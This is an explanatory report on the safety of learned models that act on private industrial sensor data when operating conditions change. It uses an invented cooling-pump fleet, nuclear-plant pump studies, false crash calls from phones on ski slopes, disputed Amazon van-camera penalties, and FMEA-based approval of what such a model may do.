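# Safety of learned models that act on private industrial sensor data when conditions change

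## Models that act on machine data, and how the data change

Condition monitoring is the practice of judging a machine's health from sensor readings such as vibration, temperature and electric current. The traditional method is to set a limit for each reading and send someone to inspect the machine when a reading crosses it. Factories, power plants and vehicle fleets increasingly use learned models instead, which are programs fitted to recorded data rather than built from rules written by an engineer. Some of these models only display their results on a screen, while others order repairs, change a machine's settings or stop it.

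A learned model works well as long as the machines it runs on resemble the machines that supplied its data. That resemblance can fade unnoticed as parts wear, seasons change and companies buy new sites. Reliability engineers, whose discipline is older, use tests and service records to estimate how often equipment will fail and in what ways. They then use design, spare capacity, inspection and maintenance to reduce the risk to a level the owner can accept. These methods were developed for equipment such as pumps, valves and relays, so anyone who must approve a learned model has to work out which of them still apply.

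### The pumps and their sensors

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A company owns 1,000 cooling-water pumps, each with its own electric motor, spread over many sites. A supplier has fitted a model to past readings from some of the pumps. At first the model only raises alerts. Later the company lets it schedule repairs, and eventually slow or stop pumps.

Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Technologies Achieving Risk-Informed Condition-Based Predictive Maintenance*, studied similar pumps in real use, which push cooling water through the condensers of two nuclear plants in New Jersey, Salem and Hope Creek. Each of Salem's two reactor units has six of these pumps, and Hope Creek has four. Sensors at Salem record the motor's current, the temperature of its windings and bearings, its vibration, and the water temperature on either side of the condenser.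 Sampling rates vary widely. A vibration sensor takes 512 samples a second for 3.2 seconds at a time, the plant computer stores most other readings once a minute, and staff log the pump's inlet pressure by hand every twelve hours.

Machine data reflect the machine's health and its operating conditions, such as speed, load, weather and the product on the line. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, separate control variables, which an operator or a control system sets, from sensor measurements, which show how the machine responds. For example, a healthy pump draws less current when an operator slows it down. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from mistaking a change in operating conditions for a change in health, or the reverse.

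### The four common tasks

Anomaly detection identifies departures from normal behaviour without diagnosing their cause. It usually relies on a normal-behaviour model, which engineers train only on data from healthy operation. Sun and Fink use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each set of readings into a compact code and then rebuilds the readings from it. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings. The difference between a measured value and the model's expected value, called the residual, stays small while the machine behaves as it did in the training data, and a large residual raises an alarm. This approach needs no examples of faults, which are scarce because owners design and maintain critical machines to prevent failures.

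An autoencoder can detect a fault only if the fault changes the readings in a way that the network reconstructs poorly. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an autoencoder on the Salem pumps, setting the alarm threshold at the largest error that healthy data had produced. It had moderate success detecting waterbox fouling, in which river grass and debris clog the chamber that feeds the condenser tubes. It missed every instance of a fault in the diffuser, the fixed passage that slows the water as it leaves the impeller.

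Diagnosis, or naming a fault, requires labelled examples of each fault, and some of Salem's faults occurred only once between 2009 and 2020. Walker and colleagues trained three diagnostic models on three labels: healthy, fouled and diffuser fault. The models' majority vote was right in three of four test cases. In the other case, the neural network correctly identified fouling, but the other two models outvoted it. The models would have given a pump with a failing bearing one of the same three labels.

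Predicting remaining useful life means estimating how long a machine can run before it fails or drops below acceptable performance. This is the most useful estimate for maintenance planners, but it is hard to check because an owner who repairs a pump in time never finds out when it would have broken.

Telematics is the data that vehicles send to a central system about their location, motion, engine, battery or driving. Scoring turns this data into a number used to rank drivers or vehicles. A fleet manager might use the score to choose which vans to inspect, and an insurer might use it to set a premium. The outcomes that a driver's score is meant to predict, such as crashes or claims, are rare and become known late, and a driver may lose money or work because of a wrong score.

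### From display to control

How much damage an estimate can do depends heavily on what the owner has connected to it. The steps for the invented fleet are as follows.

| Step | What the model does | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows a health estimate beside the readings | An engineer's time | False reassurance, though routine inspection may still find the fault |
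| Alert | Calls an engineer to look at a pump | Time, and less attention for the next alert | Nobody looks until another symptom appears |
| Recommendation | Proposes a repair and a date | A sound part replaced early, if the engineer agrees | A needed repair put off |
| Automatic work order | Books the crew, the parts and the stoppage | Labour, parts and a healthy pump out of service | The crew goes to other pumps while this one gets worse |
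| Direct control | Slows or stops the pump | Lost cooling, possibly at many pumps at once | The pump runs on until it is damaged |

At Salem, the loss from the last step depends heavily on how many pumps stop together. With one to three of a unit's six pumps out, the unit produces less electricity, and with four or five out, the reactor shuts down. A technician who wrongly stops a pump stops only that one, but a model that misreads warm river water could stop all six for the same reason. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate items fail together. The cooling-water system at these plants is not a safety system, so the loss there is electricity and money. Wrongly stopping a pump that cools a chemical reactor could also create a safety hazard.

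The effect of a needless work order also depends on the season. At Hope Creek, it wastes some labour in February but reduces output in July, because the plant needs all four pumps for full power in summer and only three for the rest of the year. Delaying necessary work can also reduce output. At one Salem pump, the readings began to drift on July 23, 2018, and the unit's output rose by 30 to 40 megawatts after the crew cleaned the waterbox on August 25.

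The *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, includes an official scale of this kind. Above "AI not used" it has four levels: insight; collaboration, where a person vets and carries out what the algorithm recommends; operation, where the algorithm acts under human oversight; and full autonomy. The regulator expects that higher levels may need more scrutiny. These levels do not correspond exactly to the five steps. The insight level includes business process automation that cannot affect plant safety, security or control, so an automatic work order for a minor pump could be classed as insight even if no human checks it. The levels therefore depend on both who makes the decision and how much the decision can affect, and an approver needs to know both.

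The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A relay that stops a motor at a fixed temperature is automation, because somebody wrote the rule. An autonomous system learns from data both when to act and what to do. So when the company in the example lets the model decide to stop pumps, it gives up having a person write the rule for stopping them, even if a simple trip switch could already stop them.

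*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* advises owners of computers that run physical equipment to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The guidance, from American, Australian and allied cybersecurity agencies including CISA and ASD's ACSC, also warns of risks when AI has less control. False alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

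### What distribution shift means

Write $x$ for the readings and settings that go into the model and $y$ for the outcome it should report, say "clean" or "fouled". The training data follow some joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ and the data in use follow another, $p_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x,y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on education software whose definitions are general, sorts the possibilities by splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

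$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

**Covariate shift** is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose a heatwave warms the river beyond anything in the training data. A pump with a given set of readings is as likely to be fouled as before, but the readings now fall in a range where the model had no training examples to constrain its answer.

**Label shift** is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose a wet spring washes debris into the river, and fouling becomes common. A fouled pump looks just as fouled pumps always did; there are simply more of them. This sounds harmless and isn't, because, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, $p(y\mid x)$ need not stay the same when $p(y)$ moves. Take a warning pattern that shows up in 90% of fouled pumps and 5% of clean ones. If 2% of pumps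 are fouled, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a pump with the pattern is really fouled as

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 27\%.$$

If 20% are fouled, the same pattern means fouling 82% of the time. A model that reports a probability will be badly wrong in one of the two seasons, even though every sensor works and every pump behaves as expected.

**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so that the same readings come to mean something else. At the Salem pump mentioned above, fouling pushed the motor current from 231 to 245 amps. If the company then fitted a new type of motor that draws 245 amps when healthy, the old model would classify every pump with that motor as fouled. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* suggests that concept shift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since $p(y\mid x)$ is what a supervised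 model estimates.

Definitions of "concept shift" vary a little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) limits the term to cases where $p(x)$ does not change, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as any change in the relationship between inputs and labels. The looser definition suits pumps better, since a new motor changes both the readings and what they mean. The strict case still matters because monitoring the inputs alone cannot detect a shift that leaves $p(x)$ unchanged.

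The kind of shift an event causes also depends on the model's inputs. If $x$ leaves out water temperature, the heatwave causes a concept shift instead of a covariate shift, because a bearing at 60 °C may mean trouble in January but be normal in August. Agarwal and colleagues gave their Salem model the week of the year as an input to allow for seasonal effects. This helps in an ordinary summer but would not help much in an unusually hot one.

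Normal-behaviour models are particularly vulnerable to changing conditions because they represent only the range of healthy readings in the training data. Loads, weather, control strategy and gradual wear can move healthy readings out of that range. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that the resulting errors may be indistinguishable from those of a real fault.

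### Where the changes come from

Pure covariate or label shifts are rare in practice. The data change because of events such as a delivery of new motors, a dry summer or a takeover, so it is easier to watch for changes by source: the equipment, its surroundings, and the population of machines and users.

Equipment changes when a company buys a new pump model, when a part wears, or when a technician replaces a sensor with one that reads two degrees higher. Even machines of the same type can differ enough to make a model unreliable. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, tested models that estimate wear in an electromechanical axis from sound. When they trained the models on three devices and tested them on a fourth, accuracy fell to nearly the level of random guessing.

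Surroundings include weather, load and product. Salem draws its water from the Delaware River, where grass is worst from February to the end of May, so a model trained on autumn data would have few examples of the plant's most frequent fault to learn from. In a factory, switching to a product that needs more cooling changes the load on every pump on the site on the same day.

The population changes when a model moves to new sites, vehicles or drivers. Sun and Fink note that operators use "fleet" to mean a group of machines under one owner, typically in similar use, while manufacturers use it to mean every unit of a similar design, across different customers and environments. A supplier's model usually has to work for the manufacturer's kind of fleet, where a new unit may have almost no history of its own. Similarly, a vehicle score fitted to long-distance lorry drivers may rate city couriers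 as reckless because couriers brake so often.

The New Jersey plants show how large the effect can be for pumps. Hope Creek takes its water from a cooling-tower basin instead of the river, and its four pumps feed six waterboxes through a shared pipe, whereas each Salem pump has its own. On held-back data from Salem, the models that Agarwal and colleagues had combined across the plant's pumps scored between about 92% and 99.9%. Without retraining, they scored 77% to 81% on two Hope Creek pumps. Even these scores overstate how well the models worked, because roughly 66% of the samples from one pump and 72% from the other were healthy, so a program that always answered "healthy" would have scored nearly as well.

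Part of the explanation is that the same fault changes different sensor readings at the two plants. In the cases the team describes, fouling at Salem raised the motor current and the temperature difference across the condenser, while an early sign at Hope Creek was a rise in the pump's discharge pressure from about 41 to above 43 pounds per square inch. The Salem model had no input for discharge pressure, so the team had to drop that reading to transfer the model. Retraining one of the two model types on a fifth of the Hope Creek data raised the result for one pump above 95% but did not change the result for the other.

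### Why the data stay private

The obvious remedy is to train on data from many more sites, but owners are reluctant to allow it. Agarwal and colleagues list privacy, security, legal and commercial concerns among the reasons plants do not share data. A vehicle's location history shows where its driver sleeps, and a factory's flow rates, pressures and temperatures show how much it makes and how. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use a central store of such process data to plan more targeted damage.

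Sharing a trained model instead of the data does not fully solve the privacy problem, because the model can retain, in statistical form, readings that would otherwise soon be gone. So the supplier of the pump model may never see the sites where it will run, and the company may have to approve the model without seeing the data it was trained on.

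## Failures in the field, and what had changed

Because owners keep industrial data private, the best-documented failures of learned models on sensor data affected outsiders. Apple's phones and watches called emergency services for people who were skiing safely, and cameras in Amazon's delivery vans recorded offences that drivers said they had not committed. Neither case comes from a factory or a power plant, but in both, a model's output from sensor data has consequences before anyone checks it. The pump company is moving toward using its model in the same way.

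### Crash calls from ski slopes

Apple released Crash Detection in September 2022 on the iPhone 14 and its newest watches. Although it is a consumer feature, its model acts by itself on motion data. It uses the accelerometer, gyroscope, GPS, barometer and microphone to recognise a severe car crash, The Colorado Sun reported that December. Apple trained its motion algorithms on more than a million hours of driving and crash records, according to MacRumors. When the device detects a crash, it shows an alert for ten seconds, then sounds an alarm and vibrates for ten more. If nobody cancels, it calls the emergency number and plays a recording with the owner's coordinates.

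The activity had changed, because Apple's training data came from cars but people carry their phones everywhere. The University of Cincinnati, citing the television station WCPO, noted that an emergency centre in Ohio received 12 calls between September 18 and October 9, 2022, from iPhones whose owners were riding roller coasters at the Kings Island park. By November, after the ski season had begun, dispatchers in Summit County, Utah, were taking three to five automatic calls a day, 9to5Mac reported.

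The fullest counts come from a different Summit County, in Colorado, which has four ski areas. Its dispatch centre received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The Colorado Sun reported 71 on one December weekend, none of them an emergency, and roughly 15 to 30 a day at each of three other Colorado centres. In Japan, Digital Trends reported that emergency services in a resort area of Nagano counted 134 false calls between December 16 and January 23, mainly from Crash Detection, and that a ski area in Gifu counted 135 in the first 23 days of January. On January 20, Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2023) publicly warned about unintended calls from skiers' phones.

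The documented harm is lost time. In Cook County, Minnesota, where one dispatcher works at a time, the sheriff told Fox Business that 155 false calls since December 1 had taken up nearly 30 hours, or about 12 minutes each. When a skier in Colorado's Summit County did not answer a return call, a deputy would ask the ski patrol to search the location. The centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, said the calls were diverting resources from people who needed them and making dispatchers less sensitive to alarms. The sheriff of nearby Grand County also said the calls took time, but that they had not affected dispatch operations.

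Even a model that is rarely wrong about any one person can create a burden like this. Richtel, reporting for The New York Times, spent a Sunday morning in the Summit County centre while tens of thousands of people skied nearby. By about noon, 11 of the centre's 30 calls had come from crash detection. That is at most about one call per thousand skiers. The rate per device must be higher, since many skiers would not have owned one of the new devices. Likewise, if the pump company's model wrongly flags each pump on one day in a thousand, a fleet of 1,000 pumps will produce about one false alarm a day.

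#### Why skiing resembled a crash

Pitman, a rescuer quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023), suggested that the false alarms occur because a chairlift carries the phone much as a car would, and the owner then skis down and stops abruptly at the bottom. This is a hypothesis, since Pitman was working from the calls and not from Apple's algorithm, but it fits the fact that some calls came from people who had not fallen.

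If the readings from a ski run differ from anything a car produces, the problem is mainly covariate shift, and adding examples of skiing to the training data should help. If some of them match the readings from a real crash, the problem is concept shift, because the same jolt means different things on a road and on a slope. More training on the same inputs cannot separate identical patterns, so the model would need another input, such as the phone's position on a map of ski areas or its movement after the jolt. Dave Rossi, Summit County's communications director, suggested to Fox Business that the phone cancel the call if it detects continued movement.

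In late December, Grand County's dispatchers began using location themselves, ignoring calls from the slopes when nobody was on the line. The sheriff told Richtel that none of these calls had been a real emergency, and a passer-by usually sees a skier fall. The rule is reasonable for a centre with few staff, but a phone could correctly report an unconscious skier on an empty run and get no response. Vail's dispatchers kept returning the calls, and that same December two phones correctly reported the same car crash.

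As a safeguard, Apple gives the owner 20 seconds to cancel, but this often failed on ski slopes. Skiers wear helmets and keep their phones under thick clothing, so many did not hear the alarm or feel the vibration. This resembles a common-cause failure, because skiing both produced the false detection and kept the owner from correcting it. Testing the alarm in a car would not have revealed the problem.

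#### Apple's changes, and the feature since

Apple acknowledged that the features had called emergency services "in some specific scenarios" without a severe crash or hard fall, and said they had also helped to save several lives. In mid-January 2023 it sent four people to watch the Summit County dispatchers for a day. It had already started to change the software. Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists Crash Detection "optimisations" in versions 16.1.2, 16.2, 16.3.1 and 16.4, but does not describe them. The first came out in late November 2022 and a watch update followed in mid-December, according to MacRumors (2023).

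Summit County's calls kept rising through both releases, but the season was also getting busier and owners take time to install new software, so nobody outside Apple could tell whether the updates had worked. A fair test would compare calls per skier from devices with and without the updates on the same slopes, and the dispatch centres did not have that information.

Crash Detection was still available in November 2026, when *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car* (West, 2026) described it to drivers. The published counts of false calls used here end in early 2023, so they give no current error rate. Acting outside the intended conditions can also help. In a later case, an iPhone alerted the emergency services after a sightseeing helicopter crashed near Mount Aso in Japan, according to OECD's *AI Crash Detection on Smartphones Enables Rapid Rescue After Japan Helicopter Crash* (2026).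 That entry is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.

The evidence for the ski failures is much stronger. Separate dispatch centres in two countries logged the calls, and Apple accepted that the problem existed. The sensors and the telephone link worked, but the learned algorithm's classification was wrong. The counts are less exact than they look because several centres combined calls from Crash Detection with calls from Apple's older fall detection. Hagadone News Network's *Smartwatches lead to flurry of 911 calls on the slopes* (2023) reports that nine of an Idaho county's 64 emergency calls over the Christmas weekend came from one resort, and that the sheriff blamed fall detection on smartwatches.

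### Cameras in Amazon's delivery vans

In early 2021 Amazon began to install cameras made by Netradyne in its delivery vans. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) remains the main account of what followed. Each camera's four lenses cover the road and the driver. When the software detects an event, such as a missed stop sign or a distracted driver, it uploads the footage and sometimes plays a spoken warning in the cab.

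These events affected the income of drivers and contractors. Amazon's drivers work for small contractors, and Amazon rated both every week, partly on the camera's events. A contractor with the top rating, "fantastic", earned a bonus that one owner put at 15 cents a package. Drivers said they lost prizes and bonuses over events that were false or beyond their control.

The evidence is interviews with six drivers and the owner of one delivery company, plus some internal Amazon documents, without a measured error rate. The interviews can show that certain kinds of error probably occurred, but not how often, because Amazon then had about 115,000 contracted drivers in the United States and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

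They also mix complaints in which the software misread the scene with complaints in which it may have measured correctly but then applied a rule that blamed the driver unfairly. Amazon's internal definitions help separate the two, and the table also includes a case that a driver described to Fortune (2023) two years later.

| What drivers described | What the camera recorded | Likely source of the error |
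|---|---|---|
| A yield sign, or a dirt road with no sign at all | A missed stop sign | The learned model, which saw a stop sign that wasn't there |
| A driver scratching his beard | Use of a phone | The learned model |
| A glance at the side mirror | Distraction | Probably the model, since Amazon's three listed types were looking down, looking at a phone and talking on one |
| Stopping past the sign to see round a bush | A missed stop sign | Probably the rule, which penalised driving past a sign without a full stop |
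| Another car cutting in | Following too closely | Probably the rule, which counted any gap of 0.6 seconds or less |

The last row describes a frequent complaint. At 30 miles an hour, 0.6 seconds is about eight metres. A car that squeezes into a gap that small leaves the van too close behind it, so the camera could measure the distance correctly and still penalise the wrong driver. Amazon would have to fix this by changing the rule, for example to allow the driver a few seconds to fall back, because retraining the model would not help.

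It is harder to establish what had changed. The interviews do not cover which roads Netradyne used for training, so they cannot show that a country lane or Los Angeles traffic differed from the training data. A distribution shift is plausible for the dirt road but unproven. The documents do record a change in use. Contractors practised with the cameras for four weeks before the events began to count towards their ratings.

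That change made small errors matter more. A contractor with a "fantastic" score typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips. One false event in every 20 trips would use up that allowance, even if every driver kept a perfect distance. An engineer who only wanted to know which drivers needed coaching might consider a camera with that error rate quite good.

#### Amazon's reply

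Amazon said accidents had fallen by 48% since it installed the cameras. It also reported 77% fewer stop-sign and signal violations, 75% less distracted driving, 60% less driving without a seatbelt and 50% fewer following-distance problems. The accident figure is the most important, because the camera does not judge whether a crash has happened. The published figures did not include a comparison with similar vans without cameras, so they cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

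The other figures are harder to interpret if they come from the cameras' counts, because drivers had learned to work around the cameras. Several said they now stopped twice at an intersection, once before the sign for the camera and again where they could see. Others covered the lens with stickers. Both habits reduce recorded violations, and a stop made only for the camera adds little safety.

Amazon's reply does not contradict the drivers' accounts of false events, and the cameras may well have prevented crashes while also penalising some people wrongly. Amazon said that its employees manually reviewed every event that a contractor appealed. Four drivers and the company owner said that appeals could not succeed in most circumstances. The owner considered the process futile because there were many events, reviewing them took a lot of labour, and they were seldom overturned.

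The cameras remain in use. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026), an opinion article sharply critical of Amazon, describes drivers working under them in November 2026. Netradyne now markets its products partly on the danger of false alerts. In *The Hidden Cost of False Positives*, Cameron (2026), a Netradyne marketing manager, writes that a few wrong alerts teach drivers to ignore the next one. One example is a driver flagged for braking when another car cut in. The argument concerns the whole market and is not an admission about the cameras in Amazon's vans.

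### Disputed measurements of camera accuracy

A measured error rate would settle much of this argument, but the best-known tests of fleet cameras do not measure error rates. One of those tests ended in a legal dispute.

*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich et al., 2023) compared cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, but not Netradyne, on a test track at Virginia Tech. One driver deliberately performed six unsafe acts, including texting, rolling through stops and following too closely, in daylight, twilight and darkness. Researchers recorded whether each camera raised the correct alert. Motive, which paid for the study, announced that its camera had succeeded 86% of the time and Samsara's 21%.

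The test had weaknesses that matter to buyers. The team learned afterwards that the seatbelt alert on Samsara's device had not been properly enabled. The test used only one driver, so it could not show whether the cameras work less well for people of a different height or people who wear glasses. It also did not examine false alerts in depth, although Amazon's drivers complained about them. One detail suggests that false alerts are not limited to Netradyne. Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers at the time, and Camden and colleagues mention a known issue with false alerts.

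Samsara won $30.3 million in arbitration over Motive's advertising, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case*. The arbitrator held hearings in August 2025 and issued a sealed decision in February 2026. Motive had claimed that benchmark tests, including Virginia Tech's, showed its camera to be three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy than Samsara's at detecting unsafe driving. The arbitrator found these claims "literally false", according to a notice now on Motive's *AI Dashcam* page. Motive also took the study off its website, according to FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle*.

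The ruling concerns what Motive told customers and does not establish that Virginia Tech recorded the alerts wrongly or that Samsara's camera is better. The decision is sealed, so fleet owners cannot learn which part of the comparison the arbitrator rejected. Samsara's chief legal officer has called for Motive to let the public see it, according to Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case*.

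In a similar Virginia Tech test in 2024, a camera from another company, Nauto, gave the right alert every time (Fleet Maintenance, *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study*, 2025). A perfect score on staged offences suggests that the camera misses few events, but it doesn't measure false alerts, because a camera that raised every alert continuously would also score 100%. To measure false alerts, someone would have to review ordinary driving and count the wrong alerts per 100 trips. Amazon and its contractors have access to footage of the recorded events, but outsiders do not.

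### Why the public record is thin

Both cases became public because the people affected could talk about them. A dispatch centre logs every call, and its director can give the total to a newspaper. A driver who loses a bonus can phone a reporter. When a model triggers an unnecessary pump repair, the evidence is a work order in the owner's maintenance system, which may be known only to the owner's staff and a supplier bound by a confidentiality clause.

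The owner usually has no duty to tell anyone else about a failure. Some industries must report certain accidents, but no general rule covers every error by a learned model on industrial equipment. An accident report may also describe the damage without recording whether a model contributed to it.

Public databases do not fill this gap because they rely largely on the press. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, drew its entry on the ski calls from three news stories and uses the Vice article for the Amazon case. The number of entries therefore depends on what journalists find interesting. The labels can also be misleading. The OECD's monitor classed the helicopter rescue at Mount Aso as an "AI incident" although the system had helped the victims, so anyone counting entries as failures would include it.

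Near misses leave even less of a record. When an engineer notices a wrong recommendation and ignores it, nothing breaks and nobody files a report. Missed detections are also hard to see, because a phone that fails to detect a crash makes no call. Richtel interviewed a woman whose watch regularly raised alarms during her spin classes but did not react when she fell hard while running for a bus. That fall would never appear in dispatch logs. The public evidence on these devices is therefore mostly about false alarms, and it does not show that they miss few real crashes.

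Incidents can also rise for reasons other than a learned model. Foden-Vencil (2023), in *Oregon's 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls*, reported that accidental emergency calls in Oregon increased by 40% in a year. A state official linked the latest increase to Android's SOS features and mentioned Apple's crash detection only as an earlier example. An SOS shortcut that responds to button presses needs no learned model, so the Oregon total is not a count of model failures.

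The pump company cannot calculate a failure rate from the published counts, because they lack a denominator, such as the number of devices on the slopes or the number of trips driven. The counts also vary between places for reasons nobody has measured. While Colorado's centres were struggling, The Spokesman-Review reported that one ski resort on the Idaho–Montana border knew of a single unintended call from an Apple Watch, and that officials near Spokane, Washington, saw no cause for concern. Fewer skiers, fewer new phones or different terrain could each explain the difference.

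The small number of published plant incidents also doesn't show that industrial models are safe, because outsiders can't tell an owner whose model performs well from one that keeps its failures private. The pump company can use these cases to decide what to look for, such as a safeguard that fails in the same conditions as the model, or a rule that turns a correct measurement into an unfair penalty. To learn how often its own model fails, it will need records from its own pumps, including the alerts engineers dismissed and the faults the model missed.

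## Deciding what the model may do, and in which conditions

Before the pump company lets its model book repairs or stop pumps, someone has to work out what could go wrong and in which conditions the model may do these things. Reliability engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for the first task. An FMEA is a table that lists the ways each part can fail, the effects and likelihood of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. The second task produces an operating envelope, the written range of equipment and conditions for which the company approves the model.

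### An FMEA for the pump model

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes how to apply the method to machine learning. For each way of failing, a team identifies the effect, the cause and the controls that would reveal it. It gives scores from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$), then multiplies them into a risk priority number, which decides what to fix first:

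$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Each score needs a defined scale, or two engineers will mean different things by a 5. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) defines an occurrence scale from below 0.01% ("failure unlikely") to above 5%. Its third score, lack of detectability, rises from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes unnoticed to more than 1 in 5. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* instead describes a detection score that rises as detection becomes more likely. Multiplying by that score would move the failures that are hardest to detect down the list.

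The table below uses the medical anchors and invented figures. It counts occurrence per pump per month, so 1% means ten of the 1,000 pumps each month. If the company spaces the scores by equal ratios between the two ends, each extra point of occurrence roughly doubles the frequency.

| Failure | Likely cause | Effect | Who would notice | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bearing fault | Few examples of this fault in the training data | The pump runs until the bearing seizes | A technician on a routine round, about half the time | 7 | 3 | 10 | 210 |
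| Needless stop | Healthy but unusual readings | One pump stops cooling | The control room, at once | 4 | 8 | 1 | 32 |
| Wrong reading after a sensor swap | A new sensor version reads two degrees low | A late alert for a hot bearing | Nobody, unless someone compares the two sensors | 5 | 5 | 10 | 250 |

The occurrence scores come from counts. The fleet has two bearing faults a month and the model misses one in four, so it misses one every two months, or 0.05%. It also stops ten pumps a month needlessly. Crews fit two of the new sensors a month and nobody removes them, so 24 pumps would have one after a year. If the third row were scored by the number of pumps affected, its occurrence score would then rise from 5 to 9.

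The sensor swap ranks first even though its effect is milder than that of a seized bearing. It is also easy to fix, because the technician can record the sensor's version and compare the old and new readings before leaving the site. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as an example of data drift, its term for inputs that depart from the training data.

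The needless stop ranks last because the control room sees it immediately, but seeing it does not restore the cooling. If an unusually warm river made the model stop every pump on a site at once, the event could score 10 for severity and 1 for each of the other two factors. The product would be only 10, so the event would rank below a single needless stop. The company should therefore review every row with a high severity, whatever its product.

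It also has to repeat the exercise whenever it gives the model more authority. While the model only raises alerts, the second row does not apply, and the first is less serious if engineers still inspect pumps on the old schedule. The scores are expert judgements made in advance, so the medical paper recommends that a team from several professions set them. For the pumps, that means at least an operator, a maintenance technician and somebody who understands how the supplier trained the model.

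### Why one likelihood score misleads

Much of the method works unchanged for a learned model. A seized bearing does the same damage whether a model or a technician missed the warning, so engineers can trace effects and rank hazards as before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that engineers working on road vehicles give each hazard an integrity level, which the safety requirements inherit. TR 5469 likewise states that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI. It also suggests a separate FMEA of the training process, where one row for the pumps might be a technician labelling a fouled pump as clean.

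The occurrence score is the weak point. Engineers can often treat the failure rate of a worn part as fairly stable for a given age and duty. A model's error rate depends on the mixture of conditions $c$ that it meets:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_c P(\text{error}\mid c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose the pump model misses 20% of bearing faults in ordinary weather and 70% when the river is very warm. If a tenth of faults occur in warm water, it misses 25% overall, the one-in-four rate used for the table. In a hot year, when 40% of faults occur in warm water, the same model misses 40%. During the heatwave, the miss rate is 70% for every pump on the river at the same time.

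The difference between a model and a worn part is one of degree, since a bearing also wears faster when it runs hot. But engineers can usually predict from physics and endurance tests whether the bearing's failure rate will rise or fall, and roughly by how much. For a model in conditions missing from its training data, there may be no basis for even a rough estimate. The company can split the first row into one for ordinary weather and one for warm water, and refuse to score any condition it has not tested.

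*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises two further problems with counting errors. First, some errors matter more than others, so the count has to be weighted, which may be hard when a model has many inputs. Second, the paper treats a decision that happens to be right as an error if the input came from the wrong domain. For example, if a model correctly passes a healthy pump of a type it wasn't trained on, a raw count records a success, but this is poor evidence about the next pump of that type. The number of successes needed to support a numerical reliability target has to be calculated separately.

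An engineer can usually fit a better seal to a pump without changing the motor, but when the supplier retrains the model on more bearing faults, any of its other outputs may change. TR 5469 describes this as a problem of non-separability, in which training data added to reduce one risk can disturb the measures against another, and nobody can test each measure separately. The company therefore has to rescore all three rows after retraining.

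An FMEA also examines the system part by part, so it can miss failures that arise from interactions between parts. Suppose the model slows a pump because of vibration. The motor then draws less current, which the model misreads as a sign of recovery, even though every part is working as designed. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* pairs FMEA with system theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses people want to avoid and examines the control and feedback loops in the whole system, including the people in it. The pump company needs STPA most once the model's actions can change its later readings.

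### Writing the operating envelope

TR 5469 advises developers to define the limits of a system's operating domain as precisely as possible, either by its input data or by a profile of its use. The company needs both for the pumps. It has to list the permitted motors because a list of permitted readings would not reveal that someone had changed the motor, and it has to limit the readings to exclude conditions such as a heatwave. Part of the operating domain might look like this:

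| Subject | What the company approves | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Pump types A and B with their original motors | Fixed alarm limits and inspection replace the model |
| Sensors | Temperature sensor version 2, mounted on the bearing housing | The model loses control of the pump until a technician has compared the readings |
| Ranges | River water from 2 to 26 °C; speed from 50% to 100% | The model may raise alerts but not book repairs or stop pumps |
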